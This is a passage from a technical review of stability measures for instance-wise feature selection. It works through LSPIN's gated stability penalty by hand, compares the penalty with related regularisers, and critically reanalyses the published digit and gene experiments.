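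Yang and colleagues measure differences between classes in another way. For each class c they take the median of every gate over the examples of that class, which gives a set S_c of typically selected features. For C classes, diversity is then

100 · (1 − Σ J(S_i, S_j) / [C(C − 1)/2]),

where the sum includes each pair of classes once. (Their formula sums over all i ≠ j, which read literally would count each pair twice and give −100 instead of 0 when all the classes have the same set.) A score of 100 means that no two classes have a typical feature in common.

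In the example, the second type has the set {1, 7, 8}. The first type has genes 1 and 2, but gene 3 is borderline because exactly half of the cells select it. Without gene 3, the two sets share one gene out of four and the diversity is 75. With it, they share one out of five and the diversity is 80.

More seriously, the median discards any feature selected for fewer than half of a class's examples. If a selector picks different pixels for each image of a 3 or an 8, the median sets for both classes may be empty. Their Jaccard similarity is then 0/0, and software that treats this as zero would report a perfect diversity of 100 for a selector with no consistency. The formula works best when within-class agreement is already high. The average over pairs of individual masks avoids this problem because it includes every selected feature.

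### Features that can stand in for one another

So far, two genes have counted as different even if they carry the same information. When features are strongly correlated, this makes a selection look less stable than it is, as Sechidis, Papangelou and colleagues (2019), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection in the Presence of Feature Correlations*, showed for retraining stability. Bommert and Rahnenführer (2020), in *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features*, propose to give credit for near-duplicates. For two sets V and W, their score is

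[|V ∩ W| + Adj − E] / [√(|V|·|W|) − E],

and the score for a whole collection is the average over pairs. Adj is the credit for similar features, and E is the average value of |V ∩ W| + Adj for random sets of the same sizes.

They compare four ways of defining the credit and recommend the one called SMA-Count. It counts the features found only in V that are similar to at least one feature found only in W, does the same in the other direction, and takes the smaller number. Taking the smaller number prevents a set with ten copies of one gene from matching perfectly with a set that contains the gene once. In their experiments, two features count as similar if their correlation is at least 0.9 in absolute value, so genes with a strong negative correlation also qualify.

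Suppose genes 3 and 4 in the example are near-duplicates in this sense. Masks A and B then agree fully, because they share two genes and get a credit of one for the swap. Masks B and C also agree fully. The average adjusted overlap rises from 1.67 to 2. The chance level also rises, from 0.9 to about 1.01, because random masks sometimes contain a matching pair. The score is (2 − 1.01) / (3 − 1.01) = 0.50, up from 0.365.

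E can be calculated exactly in this small case, but in general it requires simulation. Bommert and Rahnenführer used 10,000 random draws on real datasets. They prefer SMA-Count because the four definitions gave almost identical results and it was among the fastest to compute.

The adjusted score is suited to measuring whether the model relies on the same information for all cells of a type. But a laboratory that has to test each gene separately still has more genes to test when the model alternates between genes 3 and 4, and the unadjusted score reflects that. The adjustment also compares genes only one to one. If gene 5 carries the same information as genes 2 and 3 combined, but isn't close to either, switching from genes 2 and 3 to gene 5 still counts as disagreement.

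### Change in explanation per change in input

None of these scores considers how similar two examples are. The Lipschitz score does, and researchers use it to measure neighbour stability. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola define it for an example x as

L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖,

where e(x) is the explanation, written as a vector with one number per feature, and the maximum covers all inputs x′ within a distance ε of x. (Their own model explains its predictions with learned concepts rather than pixels, so for that model they measure the distance between inputs in terms of the concepts.) A lower score is better.

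The maximum covers every input near x, including inputs nobody has observed, so computing it requires a search. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola could follow gradients towards the worst neighbour for their own model, but had to use trial and error for LIME (40 attempts per example) and SHAP (200). A weaker search tends to miss the worst case, which makes a method look more stable than it is. Their finding that their own model was the most stable is therefore more convincing, because LIME and SHAP were tested with the weaker search.

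A search over all possible inputs does not suit masks of zeros and ones. In the earlier model with paired genes, a cell with activities (5.1, 5.1, 5.0, 5.0) gets gene 1 and a cell with (5.0, 5.0, 5.1, 5.1) gets gene 3. The cells are 0.2 apart and their masks are √2 apart, so the ratio is about 7. If the activities differ by 0.01 instead of 0.1, the ratio is about 71, and it grows without limit as the cells approach the border between the types. If there is a border within the radius, a cell's score therefore depends mainly on its distance from that border, and a few cells very close to a border can dominate the average over a dataset.

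Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also define a sample-based version, in which x′ must be an example from the dataset. It is weaker because it can miss abrupt changes between examples, but it is easy to compute and finite as long as no two examples are identical. It also makes more sense for yes-or-no features, which can't change by small amounts. For LSPIN, Yang and colleagues take the maximum over nearby examples for each example, then average these maxima over the dataset.

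The choice of ε can matter a great deal. Suppose that cell C lies at distance 1 from cell A, cell B at distance 2 and cell D at distance 2.5. The masks of A and C are identical, those of A and B are √2 = 1.41 apart, and those of A and D are 2 apart. The score for cell A is then:

| Radius ε | Neighbours of A | Lipschitz score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | no value |
| 1 | C | 0 |
| 2 | C and B | 1.41/2 = 0.71 |
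| 2.5 | C, B and D | 2/2.5 = 0.80 |

Enlarging the radius never lowers the score. With a small radius, many examples have no neighbours, so the average depends on whether one leaves them out or scores them as zero.

The score also depends on the scale of the numbers. Dividing every explanation vector by ten divides the score by ten, so the 0.80 becomes 0.08 even though the explanations contain the same information. Storing pixel brightness as 0 to 1 rather than 0 to 255 multiplies the score by 255. Comparing the scores of methods is therefore risky when their explanations have different units, as SHAP values and LSPIN's gates do. Even among masks, selecting fewer features gives an advantage, because the largest possible distance between two masks is 4 when each selects 8 pixels and only 2 when each selects 2.

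The Lipschitz score is also a poor measure of agreement within a class, because it divides the difference between two selections by the distance between the images. Two images of a 7 that are 10 units apart, with 8 selected pixels each and none in common, contribute a ratio of only 4/10 = 0.4.

### Relative versions of the score

To make methods with different scales comparable, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, replace absolute changes in the explanation with percentage changes. Their relative input stability is

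RIS(x) = max ‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖ / ‖(x − x′) / x‖,

where the divisions inside the bars apply to each entry separately, and a small constant keeps the denominator away from zero. Multiplying all explanations by ten no longer makes a difference.

Two variants change the denominator. Relative representation stability divides by the change in the model's internal representation of the input, such as the output of a middle layer. Relative output stability divides by the change in the raw class scores from which the model computes its probabilities, so it also works for models whose inner layers are inaccessible. Both variants are useful because a model can process two similar inputs quite differently. A faithful explanation then has to change, and the plain Lipschitz score would penalise it for changing.

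All three measures use only neighbours with the same predicted class. This excludes pairs such as a 4 and a similar 9 that the model tells apart, and brings the score a little closer to same-class stability. *From Movements to Metrics* (2024) applies the measures to a model that recognises human activities from skeletal motion. It computes relative input stability separately for joints, velocities and bones because the model takes each as a separate input.

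Percentage changes are undefined for most entries of a mask, because those entries are zero. Adding a small constant avoids dividing by zero, but the score then depends largely on the size of that constant. A simpler solution is to divide by the length of the whole vector, ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖e(x)‖. For masks A and B, this gives √2/√3 = 0.82, whatever the units. It also removes the advantage of very sparse masks, since two masks of equal size with nothing in common always score √2.

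### Explainers that vary from run to run

Because LIME and SHAP rely on random sampling, it is worth measuring how much their explanations of a single cell vary before comparing different cells. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, run an explainer many times on one example and record the distribution of each feature's importance score. They then measure how far apart the distributions p and q of two features are:

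d(p, q) = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q).

This distance applies the Jaccard idea to the areas under two curves. It is 0 if the distributions coincide and 1 if they do not overlap. An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number for which every two of the top k features are at least a chosen distance apart. Conti and colleagues set that distance at 0.9. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a distance of 0.9 requires the two averages to be about 2.7 standard deviations apart.

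Suppose that LIME gives genes 1 to 4 average scores of 0.50, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.19 for one cell, each with a standard deviation of 0.03. The averages then have to differ by at least 0.08. Genes 1, 2 and 3 meet this threshold, but genes 3 and 4 are too close, so the ranking is 3-stable. Yet a mask of the top three genes would be unreliable. If the scores vary independently, gene 4 overtakes gene 3 in about two runs out of five, and the mask changes from {1, 2, 3} to {1, 2, 4}. These are masks A and B, so an apparent difference between two cells may be only sampling noise.

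For masks, we therefore use the group version of the test, which Conti and colleagues describe in an appendix. It compares every selected feature with every unselected one. Here, the group {1, 2} passes and {1, 2, 3} fails. Larger groups are sometimes easier to separate than smaller ones. On a dataset about customers leaving a company, LIME's top six features formed a separate group for about 60% of the examples, while its top four did so for only about 30%.

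Conti and colleagues ran each explainer 50 times on 50 examples from each of four datasets. When the model was a random forest, SHAP's rankings were at least as stable as LIME's for every example in two of the datasets, 96% of examples in the third and 74% in the fourth. In the first two, SHAP drew enough samples that its scores hardly changed between runs. Such results depend partly on how much computing time each method gets, because more sampling reduces the noise.

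The method can also be too strict, because it compares each feature's distribution separately. If the scores of two genes rise and fall together from run to run, their order may never change even though their distributions overlap. A high value is not evidence of faithfulness. Conti and colleagues point out that an explainer gets the maximum value if it always returns the same arbitrary but distinct numbers. The measure adds little for LSPIN, whose gates contain no random noise after training.

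## Adding a stability penalty to training

Agreement scores describe a model after training. To change which features the model selects, its designers can add a penalty to the training loss for giving different masks to similar examples. LSPIN has such a penalty, and it is simple enough to work through by hand.

### From an image to its gates

LSPIN's selector, which Yang and colleagues call the gating network, reads an example and outputs a number μ between −1 and 1 for each feature. For the blood cells, it had one hidden layer of 500 units between its 2,000 inputs and 2,000 outputs. During training, each gate is

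z = max(0, min(1, 0.5 + μ + ε)),

where ε is fresh random noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ = 0.5. If the sum is 0 or less, the gate is shut. If it is 1 or more, the gate is fully open, and in between it lets through that fraction of the feature's value.

The noise makes it possible to train a nearly on-off gate, because the probability that the gate opens rises smoothly with μ. The noise also means that training can bring back discarded features. Even at μ = −1, the gate opens a little in about 16% of draws, so the predictor still occasionally receives the feature.

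| μ | Gate without noise | Probability that the noisy gate is above 0 | Variance of the noisy gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.017 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.077 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.129 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.077 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.017 |

Adding up the probabilities in the third column over all features gives the expected number of open gates,

Σ Φ((μ + 0.5)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. LSPIN uses this sum as its sparsity penalty. An actual count of open gates would jump from one whole number to the next, but the expected count has a gradient everywhere.

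Yang and colleagues chose σ = 0.5 because it makes that gradient largest at the start of training, when every μ is close to 0. The gradient at μ = 0 is 0.48, compared with 0.35 for σ = 1 and about 0.00001 for σ = 0.1. When σ is 0.1, the noise almost never shuts a half-open gate, so a small change in μ has almost no effect on the count.

The expected count is much higher than the number of features the model finally selects. For an MNIST image with 8 gates at μ = 1 and the other 776 at μ = −1, the expected count is about 131, because each gate at μ = −1 still has a 16% chance of opening.

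To make predictions, LSPIN leaves out the noise and sets each gate to max(0, min(1, 0.5 + μ)). A gate is then fully open if μ is at least 0.5 and shut if μ is −0.5 or less. Values in between produce partly open gates, which made up at most 3.5% of the gates on test data in Yang and colleagues' artificial datasets.

### The loss and one training step

The loss is the average over examples of

prediction error + λ₁ · (expected number of open gates) + λ₂ Σ K_ij ‖z_i − z_j‖².

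Here λ₁ is the sparsity weight and λ₂ is the stability weight. The sum runs over the other examples j, K_ij is the kernel's value for examples i and j, and ‖z_i − z_j‖² is the squared distance between their gates. For masks of zeros and ones, this squared distance is the number of features selected for exactly one of the two examples.

On MNIST, Yang and colleagues trained with batches of 100 images. One step works as follows:

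1. The selector computes 784 values of μ for each image.
2. The algorithm adds noise to each value and clips the result, which gives the gates.
3. It multiplies each image by its gates, and the predictor turns the result into probabilities for the ten digits.
4. It computes the loss. The stability term has no simple formula like the one for the number of open gates, so the algorithm uses the noisy gates it has just drawn.
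5. It changes the weights of both networks a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

The two penalties do not involve the predictor's weights, so they directly affect only the selector. The predictor then has to adapt to the pixels it receives.

The algorithm computes gates only for the current batch, so an image's partners must come from the other 99 images, which makes 4,950 pairs per step. The loss as written does not divide the sum by the number of partners, so doubling the batch size would roughly double the stability penalty relative to the prediction error. A stability weight of 0.1 therefore means little without the batch size and the kernel.

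Yang and colleagues trained for 300 epochs (passes through the data) and kept the stability weight at 0 for the first 200. They found that this made training steadier. The likely reason is that all images start with nearly the same gates, and a strong early penalty would keep the selector from learning any differences.

### A pair worked by hand

Suppose two examples have the masks (1,1,0,0) and (1,0,1,0), the kernel gives the pair 0.8, and the stability weight is 0.1. The masks differ in features 2 and 3, so the squared distance is 2 and the penalty is 0.1 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.16. (The full loss counts each pair twice, once for each member, which amounts to doubling the weight. The figures here count it once.)

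| Change | Masks afterwards | Stability penalty | Open gates in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1,1,0,0) and (1,0,1,0) | 0.16 | 4 |
| The first example drops feature 2 | (1,0,0,0) and (1,0,1,0) | 0.08 | 3 |
| The first example adds feature 3 | (1,1,1,0) and (1,0,1,0) | 0.08 | 5 |
| The first example swaps 2 for 3 | (1,0,1,0) and (1,0,1,0) | 0 | 4 |
| Both drop the feature they do not share | (1,0,0,0) and (1,0,0,0) | 0 | 2 |

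The second example has the same options, with features 2 and 3 swapped. In either example, dropping the unshared feature or adding the other example's unshared feature halves the stability penalty. Dropping a feature also lowers the total loss by λ₁, while adding one raises it by λ₁, so the two penalties together favour smaller masks. The first example's mask should keep feature 2 only if dropping it would raise the prediction error by more than 0.08 + λ₁.

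The swap reduces the penalty to zero without changing the number of features. If features 2 and 3 are near-duplicates, the swap barely reduces accuracy, and the penalty has removed an arbitrary difference. But if the first example really depends on feature 2, a large enough penalty weight will force the same swap and make the prediction for that example worse.

An example's penalty also depends on how many of its partners differ from it, so the penalty is largest for small groups that need features of their own. Suppose ten examples all have a kernel value of 0.8 with one another. If a certain feature is selected for only one of them, that example differs from nine partners, and its penalty is 9 × 0.08 = 0.72. If the feature is selected for five, each of those differs from five partners, and its penalty is 5 × 0.08 = 0.40.

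### Why noise pushes gates to the ends

The example above used masks of zeros and ones, but training uses noisy gates. Write each gate as its mean m plus a random deviation with variance v. If the two examples have independent noise, the product of their deviations averages to zero, which leaves

E[(z_i − z_j)²] = (m_i − m_j)² + v_i + v_j.

The first term vanishes when both examples have the same mean gate, but the variances remain. For example, two copies of an image with μ = 0 at some pixel have an expected squared distance of 0.26 at that pixel. If μ is 1 or −1 instead, the expected squared distance is 0.03.

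The stability penalty therefore pulls examples together and also pushes each gate towards fully open or fully shut. The push on the gates depends on drawing the noise separately for each example. If two examples with the same μ received the same noise, their gates would always be identical, and the distance between them would be zero whether the gates were half open or shut.

Noise in the gates makes the penalty's value during training a poor measure of disagreement between masks. For two MNIST images with identical 8-pixel masks, noise alone produces an expected squared distance of about 26 over the 784 gates. If the two masks have no pixels in common, the distance rises by only about 13. Distances computed from the gates without noise are a better way to track stability during training.

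### From separate masks to a single one

Two examples are linked if their kernel value is positive. With a very large stability weight, any difference between the masks of linked examples raises the loss more than better predictions can lower it, so linked examples end up with the same mask. If A is linked to B and B to C, all three share a mask, even if the kernel value for A and C is 0.

The Gaussian kernel is positive for every pair of samples, however distant, so a large enough weight on the stability penalty would turn LSPIN into a global feature selector with one mask for the whole dataset. The prediction error and the sparsity penalty would still determine which mask that is.

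In practice, a kernel value of one in a million may as well be zero, so the outcome depends on the kernel's width h. The two-group regression from earlier shows how much. The correct masks of the two groups differ in four features, and examples from different groups are typically about 5 apart. In a batch with 50 examples from each group, the correct masks would cost each example about 50 × 4 × λ₂K. With λ₂ = 0.1, this comes to:

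| Width h | Kernel value at distance 5 | Cost per example of the correct masks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000004 | 0.00007 |
| 2 | 0.044 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 12 |

A model that ignores every feature and always predicts the average outcome has a mean squared error of about 4.9 on this task, so the correct masks can reduce the error by at most that much. With a width of 5, the penalty on the correct masks is larger than this, and training would favour masks that are more alike and wrong for at least one group. With a width of 1, the penalty for differences between the groups is close to zero. Since the width matters as much as the weight, it makes sense to look at typical distances in the data before choosing either.

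### Similar inputs or the same label

LSPIN's kernel compares inputs, so the labels enter the loss only through the prediction error. Yang and colleagues write that the kernel should reflect the affinity between two samples and give the radial basis function as an example, but they do not name the kernel they used on MNIST.

The penalty therefore does little to align the masks of a 7 with a crossbar and a 7 without one, but it pulls together the masks of a 4 and a similar-looking 9. If the selection becomes steadier across a whole class, that is because images of the same digit tend to look alike.

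Training directly for same-class stability would require only the label-based kernel described earlier. With a very large penalty weight, each class would get a single mask. The 4s and 9s could have entirely different masks, but all 7s would share one because the kernel would link them, however they were written.

The stability penalty would fall most heavily on rare subtypes. Suppose a batch contains 100 examples of one class, and five of them need a feature that the rest do not. Each of the five differs from 95 others on that feature, while each of the 95 differs from only five, so the penalty per example is 19 times as high in the small group. As the penalty's weight increases, the rare subtype would probably be the first to lose its own features. Multiplying the label kernel by a Gaussian kernel reduces this problem if the subtypes are far apart.

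With a label-based kernel, the selector also has to classify each new image, because its mask depends on the class and it does not receive the label. If it mistakes a 7 for a 1, the predictor gets the pixels chosen for a 1, which may not include the ones that would correct the mistake. Masks that differ by class also make label encoding more likely.

Rare classes also pose a practical difficulty. If a class makes up 1% of the data, about three out of four random batches of 100 contain no pair of examples from it, so the penalty does nothing for that class in those batches. Drawing several examples of each class for every batch would solve this.

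Neither kind of kernel keeps the masks of different classes apart, because a kernel value of 0 only means that the penalty ignores the pair. When Yang and colleagues looked for genes that mark cell types, they wanted different masks for different cells, so they replaced the stability term with

λ₂ Σ (1 − K_ij) · (−‖z_i − z_j‖²).

This term lowers the loss when dissimilar cells have different gates, but it does not push similar cells toward the same gates. Because the sign is reversed, the variances from the noise now lower the loss. The term on its own therefore favours half-open gates, and the sparsity penalty has to close the ones that the predictor does not need. Yang and colleagues fixed λ₂ at 1 and tried sparsity weights from 1 to 50.

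### Holding other things steady

LSPIN extends the linear method in *Localized Lasso for High-Dimensional Regression* (Yamada, Takeuchi and colleagues, 2016). The self-explaining neural networks (SENN) of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola have a stability penalty that does not use pairs of examples. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (Plumb, Perer and colleagues, 2019) presents ExpO, which trains an ordinary model so that methods such as LIME can explain it better afterwards. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) penalises an image classifier for relying on different regions in an image and its flipped or rotated copy.

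| Method | What the penalty holds steady | Between which inputs |
|---|---|---|
| LSPIN | gates | training examples with similar inputs |
| Localized Lasso | coefficients | training examples that a graph links |
| SENN | the match between coefficients and gradient | none, since it uses one input at a time |
| ExpO, stability version | the model's output | an example and random points near it |
| Method of Jiao and colleagues | the order in which a search selects regions | an image and a transformed copy |

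The Localized Lasso gives every training example i its own vector of linear coefficients w_i and minimises

Σ (y_i − w_i·x_i)² + λ₁ Σ r_ij ‖w_i − w_j‖ + λ₂ Σ ‖w_i‖₁²,

where r_ij is the strength of the link between two examples and ‖w_i‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Here λ₁ is the stability weight and λ₂ the sparsity weight, the reverse of LSPIN.

The distance in the stability term is not squared, so the penalty can make the coefficients of linked examples exactly equal. Suppose two linked examples would have coefficients 0 and 1 without the penalty, and the loss for each is the squared distance from that value. An unsquared penalty with weight p shrinks the gap between them to 1 − p, so they become equal at p = 1. A squared penalty leaves a gap of 1/(1 + 2p), which is still a third at p = 1 and never reaches zero. Because its penalty is unsquared, the Localized Lasso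 can sort examples into clusters with identical coefficients. LSPIN can produce identical masks even with squared distances, because clipping sets most gates to exactly 0 or 1.

Penalising coefficients can also do harm where penalising gates would not. In the variant of the two-group regression, feature 3 has opposite effects in the two groups. LSPIN's penalty would not change the gates for that feature, but the Localized Lasso would pull its coefficients for any linked examples from different groups towards each other, and so towards zero.

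Yamada and colleagues used the method to predict the toxicity of 53 drugs from the activity of 1,106 genes, linking each drug to its five nearest neighbours. The model selected 63 genes on average, with a typical error of 0.76. Without the sparsity term, it used more than 1,000 genes and the error rose to 1.01, which suggests that a stability penalty alone does not produce a short list of genes.

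The method has no selector to compute a new example's coefficients from its features. Instead, it finds the vector with the smallest weighted sum of distances to the coefficients of linked training examples. *A Bayesian approach to multi-task learning with network lasso* (2021) notes that performance depends on how these links are determined. LSPIN similarly depends on its kernel during training, but no longer needs it once trained.

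SENN makes a prediction f(x) by multiplying concepts h(x) by coefficients θ(x) that depend on the input, and usually adding up the results. Its loss is

prediction error + λ ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)‖ + ξ · (reconstruction error),

where J(x) describes how the concepts respond to small changes in the input. The last term makes the concepts retain enough information to reconstruct the input. If the concepts are simply the input features, the middle term is the gap between the model's gradient and its coefficients. For a single feature with θ(x) = x, the model is f(x) = x². At x = 3 the coefficient is 3 but the slope is 6, so the penalty is 3. With a constant coefficient, the two would match.

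Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call this a proxy for stability, but the penalty can be zero even when the coefficients are unstable. For example, let f be the distance of a point (x₁, x₂) from the origin, with coefficients x₁/f and x₂/f. Away from the origin, these equal the gradient, so the penalty is zero. Yet the coefficients are (1, 0) at the point (0.01, 0) and (0, 1) at the nearby point (0, 0.01).

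The penalty would also do little for LSPIN. When every gate is firmly open or shut, a tiny change in the input does not affect the mask, and the gradient of a linear predictor equals the coefficients of its selected features. The penalty would therefore be zero even if the next image had a completely different mask.

ExpO minimises the average of the prediction error plus γR, where γ is a weight and R measures how hard the model is to explain near an example. Ideally, the stability version would penalise differences between the explanations of nearby points, but running LIME at every training step would take too long, and its output may have no usable gradient. Plumb and colleagues therefore draw m random points x′ near x and use

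R = (1/m) Σ (f(x′) − f(x))².

This penalises changes in the model's output rather than in its explanation. The model f(x) = 5x has the same explanation everywhere, a slope of 5, but moving x by 0.1 changes the output by 0.5 and incurs a penalty of 0.25. ExpO's other version, which targets fidelity, avoids this by fitting a linear function to the outputs at the random points and penalising only what the fit leaves unexplained. However, it needs at least as many points as features, which would mean 2,000 points for each blood cell. A variant that needs less computation changes one randomly chosen feature at a time.

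Plumb and colleagues tried the stability version on MNIST with noise of at most 0.05 per pixel, explaining each prediction by the size of its gradient at every pixel. The average squared change in the explanation fell from 6.94 to 0.0008, while accuracy stayed at 99%. But this measure depends on scale, as the Lipschitz score does, so dividing all the gradients by 93 would produce the same fall. They also report that the explanations focused more clearly on pen strokes, so the penalty probably did more than shrink the gradients. Two images of a 3 usually differ by far more than 0.05 per pixel, so the experiment has little bearing on same-class stability.

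Jiao and colleagues begin with a trained classifier and divide each image into 16 regions. A search adds one region at a time until the selected regions alone give the predicted class a score of 0.7. They then flip or rotate the image and fine-tune the classifier with a two-part loss. The first part penalizes the classifier if, at any step of the search, the counterpart of the region selected in the original doesn't beat the remaining candidates by a set margin. The second part penalizes it if all the counterparts together score below 0.7.

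The selection can therefore move with the object. LSPIN's penalty would treat a shifted stroke as a different set of pixels, but this method uses the transformation to determine which regions correspond. No such transformation links photographs of two different clocks, and the method does not compare them.

On 100 classes of ImageNet, the overlap between the regions selected before and after a flip rose from 0.14 to 0.27 for one model, while accuracy fell from 93.6% to 93.3%. Jiao and colleagues measured this overlap with the same search they used in training, which favours their method. Even at 0.27, most of the combined area appears in only one of the two selections.

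Jiao and colleagues apply their penalty only when the classifier is correct and confident and the selected area is small, so that training does not reinforce the evidence behind a mistake. LSPIN's penalty includes every image in the batch, even a 7 that the model currently classifies as a 1. Leaving misclassified images out of the sum would be easy and would prevent their masks from influencing those of their neighbours.

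Later models have reused LSPIN's gates without its stability penalty. *Hybrid Autoencoders for Tabular Data*, from 2025, uses the same clipped gates with σ = 0.5, but trains them to help reconstruct the input. Two encoders, a neural network and a set of decision trees, compress each row of a table, and a shared decoder rebuilds it. The loss combines the reconstruction errors, the difference between the two reconstructions and the difference between the two compressed versions. Each of these terms involves only one row at a time, so the loss doesn't directly reward similar rows for having similar masks. The stated loss also has no sparsity penalty. On four datasets, the correlation between the two encoders' gates ranged from 0.34 to 0.88, but this measures how well the encoders agree on the same row, not how similar the gates are across rows.

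## What the penalty did to pixels and genes

Yang and colleagues used the stability penalty in only one experiment, with handwritten digits. They used its reversed form in another, with brain cells, and set the penalty's weight to 0 in the rest. All the evidence in their paper that the penalty makes the selection more stable therefore comes from images.

### Four models of the same digits

Yang and colleagues treated MNIST as a table with 784 columns, so the networks had no information about which pixels lie next to each other. They compared two versions of LSPIN, one with an ordinary neural network as its predictor and one with a linear predictor, and gave each a stability weight of 0 and then 0.1:

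| Predictor | Stability weight | Accuracy (%) | Median pixels | Lipschitz score | Faithfulness | Diversity | SVM accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear | 0 | 98.45 | 7 | 0.256 | 0.987 | 99.84 | 98.43 |
| Nonlinear | 0.1 | 98.29 | 6 | 0.065 | 0.917 | 99.39 | 98.42 |
| Linear | 0 | 98.26 | 7 | 0.294 | 0.950 | 99.14 | 98.22 |
| Linear | 0.1 | 98.18 | 6 | 0.098 | 0.926 | 99.05 | 96.23 |

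Faithfulness here is the correlation between a pixel's importance and how much performance drops when the pixel is removed. The last column shows the accuracy of a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier, on the masked images.

The Lipschitz score fell by 75% in the nonlinear version and by 67% in the linear one. The smaller masks explain little of this, because the maximum distance between two masks falls by only 7%, from √14 = 3.74 with 7 pixels each to √12 = 3.46 with 6. If nearly all the gates are fully open or shut, most of the fall must come from neighbouring images sharing more of their selected pixels.

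The paper gives neither the radius nor the scale of the pixel values, so it is harder to tell how many pixels this amounts to. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the radius is 6, two neighbours whose masks differ in even one pixel have a ratio of at least 1/6, or 0.17. Under these assumptions, an average score of 0.065 means that at most 39% of the images can have a neighbour with a different mask. The score without the penalty, 0.256, is too high to set such a limit.

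Without the penalty, LSPIN was about as stable as L2X (0.268) and TabNet (0.265), a network that selects features in several steps. LSPIN's low scores seem to come from the penalty rather than the gates.

### What the steadier masks cost

Accuracy fell by 0.16 percentage points in the nonlinear version and 0.08 in the linear one. The paper doesn't state how many test images this experiment used, but MNIST's standard test set has 10,000. On that set, the nonlinear model would have made 171 mistakes instead of 155, and the linear model 182 instead of 174.

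Differences this small could easily be chance. Since both nonlinear models classified the same images, statistical significance depends on how many images exactly one of them got right. The 16 extra mistakes would be significant at the usual 5% level only if that number were 66 or lower, so the models would have to share at least 130 mistakes. Training the same model again with another random seed might also change its accuracy by a similar amount. Yang and colleagues give a single figure for each model, so the table doesn't show how large that variation is.

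The fall in faithfulness is more concerning. A correlation of 0.987 leaves 2.6% of the variance unexplained, while one of 0.917 leaves 16%. In the linear version, the unexplained share rose from 10% to 14%. The penalty may cause this by rewarding the selector for including a pixel just because similar images include it. The gate for that pixel would then be open even though removing the pixel barely affects the prediction.

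The test may also be partly responsible. Jiang and colleagues object that it removes features without retraining the model, so the predictor receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. Steadier masks could make this worse, because a predictor that nearly always received the same six pixels for a 3 was rarely trained with one of them missing.

The largest loss is in the last column, where the penalty lowered the SVM's accuracy by two percentage points for the linear version, more than eight times the sampling error. This doesn't fit Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the penalty improves stability "without a significant compromise for other qualities". The linear model's own accuracy hardly changed, so its predictor could still use the selected pixels, but they were less useful to a different classifier. The nonlinear version had no such loss.

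Diversity barely changed, so at a weight of 0.1 the penalty evidently did not give different digits the same mask. This was a risk because a kernel based on distance also makes the masks of a 4 and a similar 9 more alike. If the typical set for each digit has six pixels, diversity is 99.39 when three of the 45 pairs of digits each have one pixel in common.

The experiment would be more informative if it included a model without the penalty but with a sparsity weight high enough that it also selects six pixels. It would also help to test more stability weights. With only 0 and 0.1, we can't tell whether a weight of 0.02 would have brought most of the benefit, or at what weight accuracy begins to suffer.

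### Pictures instead of a score for each class

To support their claim about whole classes, Yang and colleagues show randomly chosen images of each digit with coloured dots on the selected pixels. One set of columns is for a weight of 0 and another for 0.1, and all of the pictures come from the linear version. They can show what a typical selection looks like, but not how often the model departs from it, and the paper gives no score for agreement within a digit.

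In the run where LSPIN selected a median of 8 pixels per image and 165 different pixels in all, each digit would draw on 16 or 17 pixels on average if no two digits shared any. Each image would then use about half of its digit's pixels. By a rough estimate, two masks drawn at random from the same digit's pixels would share about four of their eight, for a Jaccard similarity of roughly 0.32.

This estimate is probably too high, since different digits may share pixels that the model rarely selects. It still suggests that LSPIN restricts each digit to a fairly small part of the image. But the paper doesn't report whether the penalty was on in that run, so the penalty may have played no part in the restriction.

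One could measure stability directly by applying the formula of Nogueira and colleagues to each digit at both weights. The LSPIN code is public, so this would only require retraining the models.

### Two cell types and a hundred decoy genes

In the gene experiment, Yang and colleagues wanted the model to find the known markers of two types of brain cell, ITGAM for microglia and PDGFRA for oligodendrocyte precursors. They sampled 1,000 cells of each type. Using half of the data, they picked the 100 most variable genes that were not correlated with either marker as decoys. They then used the other 1,000 cells, with the two markers and the 100 decoys as features, and set aside 100 for testing.

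They trained the linear version with the reversed term, which rewards dissimilar cells for having different gates. It identified the cell type with 99.0% accuracy. Its selections had an F1 score of 0.995, where

F1 = TP / (TP + ½(FP + FN)).

TP is the number of correct selections, FP is the number of wrongly selected genes, and FN is the number of missed markers. If the score pools the selections for all 100 test cells, 0.995 corresponds to a single error, one missed marker or one extra gene. Selecting a wrong gene in place of a marker would count as two errors and give 0.99.

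Nearly all cells of one type must therefore have had the same one-gene mask. This is almost perfect same-class stability, and the model reached it without any penalty for differences between similar cells.

The other methods scored much lower: 0.50 for REAL-X, 0.49 for INVASE and L2X, and 0.28 for TabNet. But a method can score near 0.5 even when it selects a useful gene. Suppose a selector picks ITGAM for each of 100 test cells, and 50 of them are microglia. It makes 50 correct selections and 50 wrong ones, and misses PDGFRA 50 times, so its score is 50/(50 + 50) = 0.5. If 49 of the cells are microglia, the score is 0.49. ITGAM could still support accurate predictions for every cell, because a high value indicates microglia and a low value indicates the other type.

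A model can predict the cell type by selecting ITGAM for every cell or by selecting each type's own marker. Both solutions use one gene per cell, so the sparsity penalty penalizes them equally. The reversed term favours the second, because the squared distance between the two types' masks is 2 instead of 0. The term therefore builds the desired kind of answer into the training loss, and the other methods had no equivalent. Yang and colleagues report no run without the term, so it is unclear whether LSPIN needed it to find both markers.

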